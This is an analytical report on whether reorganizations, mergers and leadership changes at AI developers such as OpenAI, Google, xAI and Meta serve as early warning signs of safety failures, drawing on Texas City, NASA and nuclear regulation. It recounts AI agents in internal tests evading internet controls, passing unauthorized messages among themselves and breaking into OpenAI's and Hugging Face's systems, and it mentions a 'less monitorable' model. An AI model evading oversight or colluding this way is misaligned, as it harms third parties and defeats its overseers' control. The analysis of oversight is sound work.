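By March 2025, this was the only one of the board's 26 Texas City recommendations still open, according to the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. The board wants OSHA to include it in the next revision of the process safety rule. Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026* lists that revision among OSHA's long-term actions, meaning that OSHA expects to take no new step on it within 12 months. The Environmental Protection Agency plans to bring its own chemical accident rules back into line with OSHA's and remove what it considers unnecessary burdens, according to an Office of Management and Budget listing. Federal policy therefore seems to be moving away from what the board asked for.

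The board had more success with the industry. At its request, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), published a book of guidelines on organizational change in 2013. The book covers personnel turnover, the reallocation of tasks, and changes in hierarchy and policy, so it is broader than California's rule, but companies don't have to follow it.

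### Whether the reviews prevent accidents

There is little direct evidence that these reviews prevent accidents. The CSB concluded that the Texas City explosion would have been less likely if BP had assessed its organizational changes, but this is an informed judgment about one accident. The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board credits refineries with "significant improvements in safety performance" since they came into compliance with the 2017 rule, though it admits they still have significant upsets. But the board was describing the results of its own regulation, which also introduced many other requirements, including new analyses of equipment damage.

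Counting accidents in California would take a long time to show whether the reviews reduce risk. The state has 11 refineries. If each has a 2 percent chance of a major accident every year, they will have about two in a decade on average, and reviews that halved the risk would reduce this to about one. Even without reviews, there would be a 35 percent chance of one accident or none in that decade.

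Texas City also gives reasons to doubt the CSB's conclusion. BP did not act on a staffing assessment's recommendation to add an operator for startups, and the CSB found that managers generally did not follow BP's own policy on making organizational changes safely. A company among the 44 percent in the 2002 survey could have behaved just as BP did, because the survey covered what was in companies' programs, not whether anyone used them.

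A safety review of the 1999 budget cut at Texas City could easily have become just another form to complete, because the refinery had what its consultants called a "check the box" habit. Staff had checked off an analysis of where to put the trailers near the drum without doing any significant study of the hazard. They also marked startup steps as complete when they weren't, and marked an outdated version of the startup procedure as current.

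Employees may be less candid in written assessments when lawyers are involved. The Chemical Manufacturers Association advised plants to involve their lawyers before finishing an assessment. That is sensible for a company that expects lawsuits, but an employee who knows that lawyers will edit the document may hesitate to write that a job cut could kill someone.

NASA's experience suggests that acting on a known risk can be harder than identifying it. NASA predicted that moving Boeing's Shuttle work to Houston would increase risk, but Columbia launched before the plan for dealing with that risk was complete. Following HSE's advice to complete such actions before reorganizing would have addressed this failure, but someone would have had to be willing to delay the move or the launch.

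How well these rules work therefore depends largely on who can reject a change. In California, the refinery manager who certifies a staff cut may also be responsible for meeting the budget that requires it. ONR has no such conflict of interest and can stop a nuclear operator's reorganization, so the British nuclear rule is the strongest of these on paper.

Records from these reviews are also better warning signs than news of a reorganization. A record that managers overruled their own review team, or cut jobs before completing the promised training, is a warning about a specific safeguard at a specific plant. California's regulator can demand such records from refineries, and ONR's inspectors can examine them at nuclear operators, but the public usually sees only the announcement of the reorganization.

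## Mergers, reorganizations and leadership changes at AI developers, 2023–2026

News of reorganizations at AI developers comes mostly from company announcements, leaked memos and former employees. Most of the record concerns OpenAI, because it has reorganized its safety work unusually often and its current and former employees talk to reporters a lot. The shorter lists for Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic therefore don't show that less changed there.

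### Mergers at Google and xAI

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, Google combined its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and the London-based DeepMind. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, took charge of the new unit, Google DeepMind. Google said that pooling researchers and computing power would help it build more capable systems safely and responsibly. The worry was that a laboratory known for long-term research would have to meet product deadlines.

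Some later changes strengthened safety work. In early 2024 Google DeepMind set up an organization for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In May 2024 the company published a framework listing the dangerous abilities that would call for extra safeguards.

In March 2025, however, almost two years after the merger, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. Google called the release experimental and about three weeks later published a card that critics found thin. That April, OpenAI, which had not merged with anyone, released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model. The merger could explain Google's lapse but not OpenAI's, whereas competition could explain both.

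Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, bought his social network X in March 2025, and his rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Musk presented the first deal as a way to combine data, computing power and an audience, and the second partly as a step toward data centers in orbit. He controlled all three companies before and after, so the deals probably changed less about who made decisions than a merger between unrelated companies would have.

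In July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, posted antisemitic comments on X. The next day xAI launched Grok 4 without a safety report, which researchers at rival companies criticized, and it published one about six weeks later. But xAI had not published a safety report for Grok 3 before the merger either, so the delay doesn't show that anything got worse. ABC15, a local television station, reports that Grok produced explicit and antisemitic content shortly after product updates, which is a reason to examine how xAI tests updates before blaming the merger.

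### Who can stop a release

On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

A law firm hired by OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that trust between Altman and the directors had broken down, and that concerns about product safety had not caused his firing. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Whichever account is right, the board's legal powers stayed the same, but any later director would know that firing the chief executive could cause most employees to leave.

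OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. That September, it made the committee an independent group of directors with the power to delay a release until they were satisfied that it was safe.

In October 2025, OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation, which can weigh a stated mission against profit. The nonprofit kept control and about a quarter of the shares. OpenAI said it needed an ordinary share structure to raise enough money. Critics objected that the nonprofit was giving up its claim to all profits above a cap, and doubted that the nonprofit could hold investors to the mission.

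The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions to the deal. When deciding safety and security matters, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' earnings, and the committee kept its power to halt a release. As written, these terms protected safety decisions from investors better than many of the deal's critics had expected.

It is harder to find out how the committee uses its power. In September 2026, U.S. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked Altman in a letter when the committee had learned of a serious incident that summer and whether OpenAI had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. Outsiders would need answers to questions like these to know whether the committee uses its veto.

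Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, had committed in its safety policy to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to do so unilaterally. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, and it promised to publish regular reports on risk. The argument has some force, but the old commitment would have mattered most when competitors were not stopping. Anthropic had never announced a pause under the old policy, so there is no record of earlier pauses to compare with what it does now.

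Anthropic also moved toward a public listing in 2026. A listing brings in new shareholders who care about quarterly results, but it also requires the company to disclose more. Anthropic had earlier created a trust that can choose a majority of its directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company. The trust's powers after a listing therefore matter more to safety than the listing itself.

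### OpenAI's safety teams

| Date | Team | What OpenAI did | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Trust and safety | Replaced the division | Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness |
| May 2024 | Superalignment | Dissolved it after about ten months | Other research teams |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | Dissolved it as its leader left | Other teams |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment | Dissolved it after about 16 months | Its seven members joined other teams |
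| Early July 2026 | Safety Systems | Put it under a vice president of research and safety | The same teams, under a new manager |
| End of July 2026 | Preparedness | Dissolved it, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies this | Separate leaders for biological, cyber and other risks |

The first change added specialists. OpenAI had stopped looking for a new head of trust and safety and split the division's work among three teams, according to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023). Safety Systems was to work on the safe release of models, Preparedness was to assess their dangers, and Superalignment was to study how to keep AI that surpasses humans doing what people intend.

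OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. In May 2024, both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," as quoted in techyes' *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken 'a backseat to shiny products'*. He also said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI said that spreading the team's members across its research efforts would help it meet its safety goals.

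OpenAI's promise of computing power is unusually useful evidence because the company announced a specific number in advance. If Leike was right, the team was short of computing power well before the reorganization that ended it, so its dissolution was a late sign of the problem.

By August 2024, nearly half of the people at OpenAI who had worked on AGI safety had left, according to a former researcher's count in Fortune (2024). OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and considered "rigorous debate" about the risks crucial. The count came from a critic, but it covered safety staff specifically, at a time when the company's total headcount was growing fast.

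Miles Brundage left that October. He had led the AGI Readiness team, which advised on how OpenAI and society should prepare for AGI. Fortune (2024) reported that he objected to increasingly restrictive limits on what he could publish, but also thought he could be more persuasive from outside, because people often dismiss warnings from the industry as hype. His complaint was milder than Leike's. OpenAI mainly lost advice, which Brundage could still give in public.

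The most direct report of an effect on safety work came in April 2025, when people who tested OpenAI's models told the Financial Times that they now had days for work that had once taken months. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automation could well save that much time on some tests, though probably not on those where a person has to think of a new way for a model to cause harm. OpenAI had lost three safety teams or their leaders by then, but it also faced much stronger competition than in 2023, and the testers' accounts don't show which of these changes shortened the testing.

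The Mission Alignment team seems to have mattered less to testing. OpenAI created it in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Tech Brew (2026) reported that its leader, Joshua Achiam, said the team's research was "wrapping up." Achiam became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and left the company five months later. Nobody has reported that OpenAI dropped a test or safety report because the team closed.

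### Safety staff under research managers

In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that all the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became its interim head under Glaese. Wired's Maxwell Zeff, who saw the memo, gives the most direct account.

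Chen's reason was that OpenAI was training models faster and its release cycles had "come down greatly," so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before." He told Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026).

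Other developers had made the same move and given much the same explanation. In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and sent most of its members to the group building generative AI products. In April 2024 Google moved its responsible AI researchers into Google DeepMind, saying this would bring them closer to where it builds its models.

The explanation is reasonable. A safety researcher who is there when training starts can change how the model learns, while one who arrives a week before launch can do little except ask for a delay. But safety staff also have to judge whether a model is ready, and under the new arrangement they answer to managers who also have to get models finished. This weakness worried the Columbia Accident Investigation Board and Hopkins. aidatumpoint makes the same objection in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report*, noting that Glaese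 herself reports to Chen.

The July memo may not have changed much in practice. OpenAI had already put safety under a research leader once in the previous two years, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, published on the anonymous website Intelligibberish, relays a report that safety began reporting to Chen in the spring of 2026, while security went to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. If that is right, Chen was already in charge of safety, and the July memo added one more manager between Chen and the head of safety. The reporting line also doesn't settle whose decision would stand if Jain wanted to delay a model and Chen did not.

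Three weeks later OpenAI changed its Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team, and *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) describes the move as part of a wider restructuring. But an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain.

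The two sides largely agree on who does the work. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), different senior people are now responsible for different dangers, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin objects that "no single team now holds the whole picture." OpenAI could answer that Jain does, but Jain also has to run the rest of the safety work, and dividing that work by subject carries the same risk as Boeing's separate analyses of the Shuttle's subsystems.

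Earlier in 2026, OpenAI hired a new head of preparedness to deal with severe risks, and Engadget reported in July that this person was still there. Within about half a year, the company had both strengthened the team and divided up its work, so counting only the hiring or only the reorganization would have given the wrong impression.

Besides moving staff, Meta eliminated about 600 jobs in its AI division in October 2025. The division's head, Alexandr Wang, told employees that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision. He may be right, but in a hazardous industry some of those conversations are safety checks. As with NASA's cuts, the number of jobs eliminated doesn't show how many checks were lost.

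Departures are even harder to interpret. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists at least seven senior people who left OpenAI in the summer of 2026, before an expected stock market listing. Four had worked on safety or ethics: Heidecke, Achiam, the former safety leader Sandhini Agarwal, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who had been there less than a year. The others included the chief revenue officer and Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy. One source called the departures an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Simo, however, had a chronic illness, and Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already redistributed her duties because of her medical leave that spring. A count of executive departures would give her illness the same weight as a safety chief's exit.

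### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known incident at OpenAI happened in the same month as these reorganizations. During internal tests of their hacking abilities, AI agents got around the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The dates are in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) unless another source is named:

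| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first unauthorized message for other agents |
| Late May | An internal team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the messages; they decide the test can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, makes repairs and later resumes testing |
| 10 July | Wired reports the reorganization of the safety teams |
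| 10–12 July | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems |
| 19 July | A security alert starts the investigation that uncovers the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| End of July | OpenAI divides up Preparedness, according to the Financial Times |

The June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The July reorganization did not cause the incident, because the agents' behavior began two months before the reorganization. The earlier changes could have contributed, but OpenAI, like BP, reorganized so often that the timing is weak evidence. Nobody has shown that any particular change affected how staff handled the warnings.

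The handling of the warnings is a better place to look for effects of organizational change. One team saw the messages in May, but OpenAI says the leaders who responded on 5 July did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. They fixed what looked like a security fault and let testing resume. McDonald's team had found a similar gap between staff and managers at NASA. If safety and security had separate chains of command by then, as the anonymous website reported, a warning could easily have been lost between them, though that is only a guess. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it detected and responded to the problem.

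The models' behavior was another sign. Zeff reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in the week of Chen's memo and said it showed concerning forms of misaligned behavior compared with earlier models. An unreleased research model was the main driver of the later break-in, and GPT-5.6 agents played a smaller part.

The reorganization may have slowed OpenAI's response. British safety guidance warns that people have extra work during organizational change, and OpenAI's safety teams were getting new managers while the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI took about a week to detect the break-in, but there is no comparable earlier incident to show whether it would have been faster under the old structure.

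Afterwards, OpenAI locked away the research model, delayed training its most advanced systems, tightened controls on internet access and put more computing power into monitoring what models write as they reason. The delay shows that OpenAI could still slow its research for safety after it put the safety teams under a research executive in July. This is evidence against the most pessimistic view of that move, but not very strong evidence, because few companies would have carried on as usual after breaking into another firm.

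OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR and Redwood depended on what OpenAI chose to give them, whereas most of the outside investigators BP and Boeing faced had legal powers and did not need the company's permission. Blumenthal, citing The New York Times, wrote that OpenAI had set the terms and provided data on only one week of the agents' activity, and he asked whether it had refused any requests.

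His letter also points to a decision unrelated to reporting lines. On 3 September, eight days after promising more monitoring, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and disclosed that it was "less monitorable" than earlier models. Adding computing power for monitors helps less if the model produces less that they can check. The decision may matter more for safety than anything in the July memo, and an outsider watching only for mergers, budgets and reorganizations would have missed it.

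### The October 2026 dismissals

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

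OpenAI said it fired the safety researchers because "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but it did not publish details of the violations.

The three gave different accounts of what they had been told. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers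 in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press.

Outsiders can't tell whether the company dismissed the safety staff for mishandling sensitive information or because they were inconvenient. A company with valuable secrets has to enforce its rules on such information, and it may have good reasons not to publish details about individual employees. But someone who wanted to get rid of inconvenient safety staff could use the same rules and the same silence.

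OpenAI certainly lost people who knew the incident well, including the person METR dealt with on technical questions. The three also wrote that the way OpenAI had carried out and explained the firings was making colleagues afraid to speak up. They were in a position to hear about that fear, but they were also in a dispute with the company. An anonymous survey like the one Telos ran at Texas City would be much better evidence, especially if OpenAI had asked the same questions before October.

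The dismissals have had no known effect on testing, safety reports or incidents. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. METR could say publicly whether that has happened, if its agreement with OpenAI allows it.

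## Testing these changes as early indicators for AI developers

Outsiders have few early signs of trouble at an AI developer, because the company decides which test results to publish and incidents come too late to serve as warnings. Mergers, reorganizations and changes of leadership come before anything fails. They have dates, and they usually become public because the company announces them or an employee leaks them. A merger is also much harder to hide than a decision to shorten safety tests.

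There is also reason to expect such changes to do the same kind of damage at AI developers as elsewhere. Safety staff there rely on managers for pay, promotion and computing power, much as NASA's safety staff relied on the programs they checked. A reorganization can change who those managers are. Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, can halt a nuclear operator's reorganization, but no regulator has that power over AI developers.

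However, some of these changes are easier to hide than a merger. In May 2024 xAI gave up its legal status as a benefit corporation, which had committed it to a public purpose as well as profit. A year later it was still calling itself one in court, and the change had not yet become public, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Outsiders also can't determine whether OpenAI's Preparedness team still exists.

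### How often developers reorganize

This count covers widely reported changes from January 2023 to November 2026:

| Developer | Changes | Number | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Firing and return of the chief executive, six changes to safety teams (one disputed), conversion to a public benefit corporation | 8 | 2.0 |
| Google | Merger of its two AI laboratories, new AGI safety organization, transfer of responsible AI staff | 3 | 0.8 |
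| xAI | Loss of benefit corporation status, merger with X, purchase by SpaceX | 3 | 0.8 |
| Meta | Breakup of the Responsible AI team, job cuts in the AI division | 2 | 0.5 |

These counts are minimums. Anthropic is missing because a count based on news reports would be near zero, which probably reflects how little outsiders hear about its internal teams more than how rarely it reorganizes them.

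OpenAI had reorganized within the previous six months for about five-sixths of the time between November 2023 and November 2026, with the only gap from April to October 2025. Even if every serious incident at OpenAI came within six months after a reorganization, the likelihood ratio would be at most about 1.2 (1 ÷ 5/6). News of another reorganization should therefore raise a 5 percent chance of disaster to about 6 percent at most.

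A longer window makes the problem worse. NASA's operations contract came just over six years before Columbia was lost. If changes happen at random at Meta's rate of one every two years, any six-year period has a 95 percent chance of including at least one (1 − e⁻³). A six-year window would therefore put every developer under warning nearly all the time.

### Changes that help and changes that harm

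The count also makes no distinction between Google's new safety organization and Meta's job cuts. Suppose half of all reorganizations raise the risk of a disaster by 50 percent and the other half lower it by 50 percent. Each one would then matter a great deal, but knowing only that a company had reorganized wouldn't help predict a disaster, because the average effect would be zero.

Sorting the changes by direction would solve this, but people often can't agree on the direction. For example, OpenAI's July 2026 merger of safety and research may have given safety staff more influence over training but less freedom to object to a release.

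An observer could at least choose a rule for judging changes in advance, because almost any change can look harmful after an incident. One such rule is to ask whether a change makes the people who can delay a release more dependent on the people who would miss a deadline because of the delay.

### Faster models and young companies

The three accidents came years after the organizational changes that critics blame for them, and AI developers' products change much faster than airliners or oil rigs. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, reported that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would double 20 times in six years, growing by a factor of about a million. That extrapolation is not a literal forecast, but a warning based on a company's reporting lines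 today seems unlikely to reveal much about systems so different from current ones.

The delay between organizational changes and an accident might be shorter at AI developers. If safety erodes a little with each decision to go ahead, the number of decisions matters more than the number of years. Boeing starts a major airliner program every several years, whereas OpenAI releases several models a year. An AI developer could therefore make as many of these decisions in a few years as Boeing makes in decades.

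But people don't learn their jobs faster when models improve. According to the MIT group's interviews at NASA, an entry-level recruit needed up to two years to become fully productive. At METR's rate, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about a hundredfold in that time. Losing an experienced safety team could therefore do more damage at an AI developer than at an oil company, even if the loss is useful as a warning for only a few months.

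AI developers also have no stable earlier period to compare with. Researchers surveyed Boeing's employees before its merger, and Amoco had run a central safety group before BP disbanded it. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team after only about ten months. That returned the company to roughly the structure it had a year earlier, so a before-and-after comparison would show little change. The decision looks much worse when compared with OpenAI's promise to give the team a fifth of the company's computing power.

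A company's own promises may therefore be the best baseline available, though a company can avoid breaking promises by making fewer or vaguer ones.

### Published scores

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the broadest comparison of AI developers. Its July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and existential safety. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence collected up to 3 June and gave the companies letter grades in the areas they knew about, without fixed weights for the indicators. A company's overall score is the average of its grades in the six areas, where an A is 4 and an F is 0. Anthropic scored highest, at 2.66, followed by OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01.

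None of the 37 indicators covers reorganizations. One covers whether a company's legal structure lets it put safety ahead of profit. The evidence for it mentions SpaceX's purchase of xAI and OpenAI's conversion, but to describe who owns and controls each company rather than as warning signs. Another indicator, on whether employees can safely raise concerns, includes departures linked to safety governance. Because each expert decides how much an indicator counts, nobody can work out how much a departure lowered a company's score.

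The same indicator includes a useful and achievable standard, an anonymous survey in which at least 70 percent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The Telos consultants measured something similar at Texas City. The entries for the nine companies mention no such survey.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the written safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria drawn partly from practice in aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management.

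Governance makes up a quarter of each score and has six headings: decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. These cover much of what Hopkins and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board cared about, but not whether a company has recently changed any of it. Governance was where companies could improve most by copying one another. The median governance score was 20 percent, while a company that adopted the best existing commitment on every governance criterion would have scored 75 percent.

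Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments, so their scores can overstate or understate what a company does in practice. They gave xAI 75 percent for its commitment to publish risk information, but also reported that xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card despite having promised to share test results. Google DeepMind scored 11 percent on governance, partly because its framework referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". According to the online compilation *Lab Safety Culture*, it does have such bodies, including a safety council led by its co-founder Shane Legg.

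### Whether the scores predict anything

Neither group has tested whether companies with higher scores go on to have fewer or less serious incidents. No AI developer has had a disaster on the scale of Deepwater Horizon, so a test would have to use smaller failures, which may not predict disasters, just as injury rates may not predict explosions. The test would also have to exclude the indicator the Institute added in 2026 for major safety incidents and companies' responses to them, because it makes past incidents part of a company's grade.

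In July 2026, the Index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, and the company's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had told the Institute that outside safety tests finished only after many employees were already using a model, and the Institute had recommended evaluating the risks of internal use first. The break-in happened during internal testing, so this criticism was more useful than the ranking. One incident can't show whether either would be reliable in general.

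Comparing editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* doesn't isolate the effect of structural changes either. xAI scored 1.17 in December 2025 and 0.65 in July 2026, five months after SpaceX bought it. But the July edition was also the first for which xAI didn't answer the Institute's survey, and reviewers were reacting to reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 over the same period.

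The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally. This counts against explaining safety policies by company structure at all, because the four companies have different owners and histories of reorganization. Competition affects all of them and is a simpler explanation.

The scores also go out of date quickly. In its survey answers, OpenAI named Johannes Heidecke and Mia Glaese as the leaders of its technical safety teams and listed Preparedness among those teams. The Institute published the answers in July, the same month OpenAI reorganized those teams.

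### What developers have to disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, including the internal governance that ensures staff follow them. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a developer violating its own framework.

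A company whose framework names a safety committee would probably have to explain abolishing it, but one whose framework refers only to "appropriate" bodies could rearrange them without publishing anything. This gives companies an incentive to keep their frameworks vague.

SB 53 also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public. Developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, likewise requires safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. Neither law requires developers to report a reorganization as such.

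The European Union's code of practice gets closer. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to define who is responsible for managing severe risks and to give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The chapter's examples of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns. But signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so outsiders may never see the details.

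OpenAI has further duties because of its 2025 conversion. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed to keep its Safety and Security Committee in the nonprofit and to give it, by contract, "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. OpenAI must promptly send the attorney general any material amendment to that contract. The committee's chair can't be a director of the company.

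Delaware also gets advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance," according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware Public Media (2025) reports that the two attorneys general will monitor OpenAI every quarter. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said she was prepared to sue if necessary.

A regulator should therefore learn quickly of a plan to weaken the committee's veto. It is less likely to learn quickly of a plan to move safety staff under a research executive, because "corporate governance" usually refers to boards, shareholders and their powers. The attorneys general could still ask about such a move at a quarterly review, but the public might not hear the answer.

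Stock market rules would add only limited information. A listed American company has four business days to report that its chief executive, chief financial officer or certain other top officers are leaving, but this usually doesn't cover a head of safety. Listed companies also report major acquisitions and, where it matters to investors, their number of employees, but no rule requires them to say how many work on safety.

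### Narrower signs

Four more specific signs might separate dangerous changes from ordinary ones. Nobody has measured their likelihood ratios at AI developers, so the case for them rests on the older accidents and on how each sign would work.

The loss of an independent reporting line is the early indicator with the best support from other industries. It applies only to companies that have such a line, and Stelling and colleagues scored nine of the 12 companies zero on having an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored highest, because its Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and release decisions and oversees its safety policy. But according to *Lab Safety Culture*, that officer in 2025 was Jared Kaplan, who was also Anthropic's chief science officer, so the title alone doesn't show that the person holding it is independent of research.

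The share of staff and computing power devoted to safety would show whether safety work is keeping up with the company's growth. The former OpenAI researcher's count in Fortune, which fell from about 30 people to 16, included only people working on AGI safety. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical safety researchers they had, only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+". A company could also raise the share by relabeling researchers as safety staff, which is easier when safety and research are merged.

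Computing power is harder to relabel than staff time if the company says what the computing power is for. A model-monitoring system uses a measurable amount of it, whereas an engineer may spend half the week on safety and half on a product.

Turnover among safety leaders is the easiest of the four to see, though counting only resignations misses much of it. *Lab Safety Culture* lists three people who led OpenAI's Preparedness team up to July 2025. One left the company, and the other two moved to other jobs inside it.

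How much such turnover means depends on how long safety leaders normally stay. Suppose they change every two years on average at a stable company and every year at a troubled one. The chance of exactly three changes in two years is then about 6 percent at the stable company and 18 percent at the troubled one. That is a likelihood ratio of about 3, much better than for reorganizations in general. But these averages are invented, and someone would still have to show that companies with short-lived safety leaders have worse accidents.

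A safety review before a change can help distinguish even two companies that make the same change. Suppose both put their safety staff under the head of research, but only one reviews the move first and fixes the gaps it finds. The other should worry us more, although Texas City shows that a company can complete such a review without taking it seriously. The Institute's indicators don't cover these reviews.

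These signs shouldn't be treated as independent evidence. If two signs each have a likelihood ratio of 3 and occur independently, together they have a ratio of 9 and raise a 5 percent chance of disaster to 32 percent. If they always occur together, the second adds nothing, and the chance rises only to 14 percent. When a head of safety leaves because of a new reporting line, the departure adds little evidence beyond the reporting change itself.

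### OpenAI's July 2026 reorganization

OpenAI's decision to put its safety teams under Glaese is one of the best-documented reorganizations at an AI developer, because Zeff saw the internal memo announcing it. An outsider can still fill in only part of the picture:

| Sign | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reporting line | The safety teams report to Glaese, who reports to the chief research officer; the nonprofit's safety committee kept its approval right | Whether the head of safety can go directly to the committee, and whose view wins if research and safety disagree |
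| Share of staff and computing | OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees | How many worked on safety, and how much computing power they had, before and after |
| Turnover of safety heads | Heidecke was leaving after two years, with an interim successor | Why he left |
| Safety review before the change | The memo explained that faster training and releases required more coordination | Whether anyone assessed the risks of the move, and what they found |

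The employee figure comes from a chart of OpenAI's leadership by The Information's Stephanie Palazzolo. It is of little use without the number of safety staff, who made up about 2 percent of employees if there were 100 of them and about 9 percent if there were 400.

The change in reporting line looks like a loss of separation. Before the move, OpenAI had described Heidecke and Glaese as leading separate teams, and afterwards Heidecke's successor reported to Glaese. But Glaese's specialty is alignment, so the move differs from putting inspectors under a plant manager with a production bonus. Outsiders also don't know how independent Heidecke had been.

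Turnover is a clearer sign. The commentary *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* calls Heidecke the fifth or sixth senior safety leader to leave OpenAI in two years, "depending on how you count". According to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, OpenAI was still looking for a permanent replacement, so it reorganized the teams before deciding who would run them. His departure and the new reporting line were part of the same upheaval, so they count as little more than one sign.

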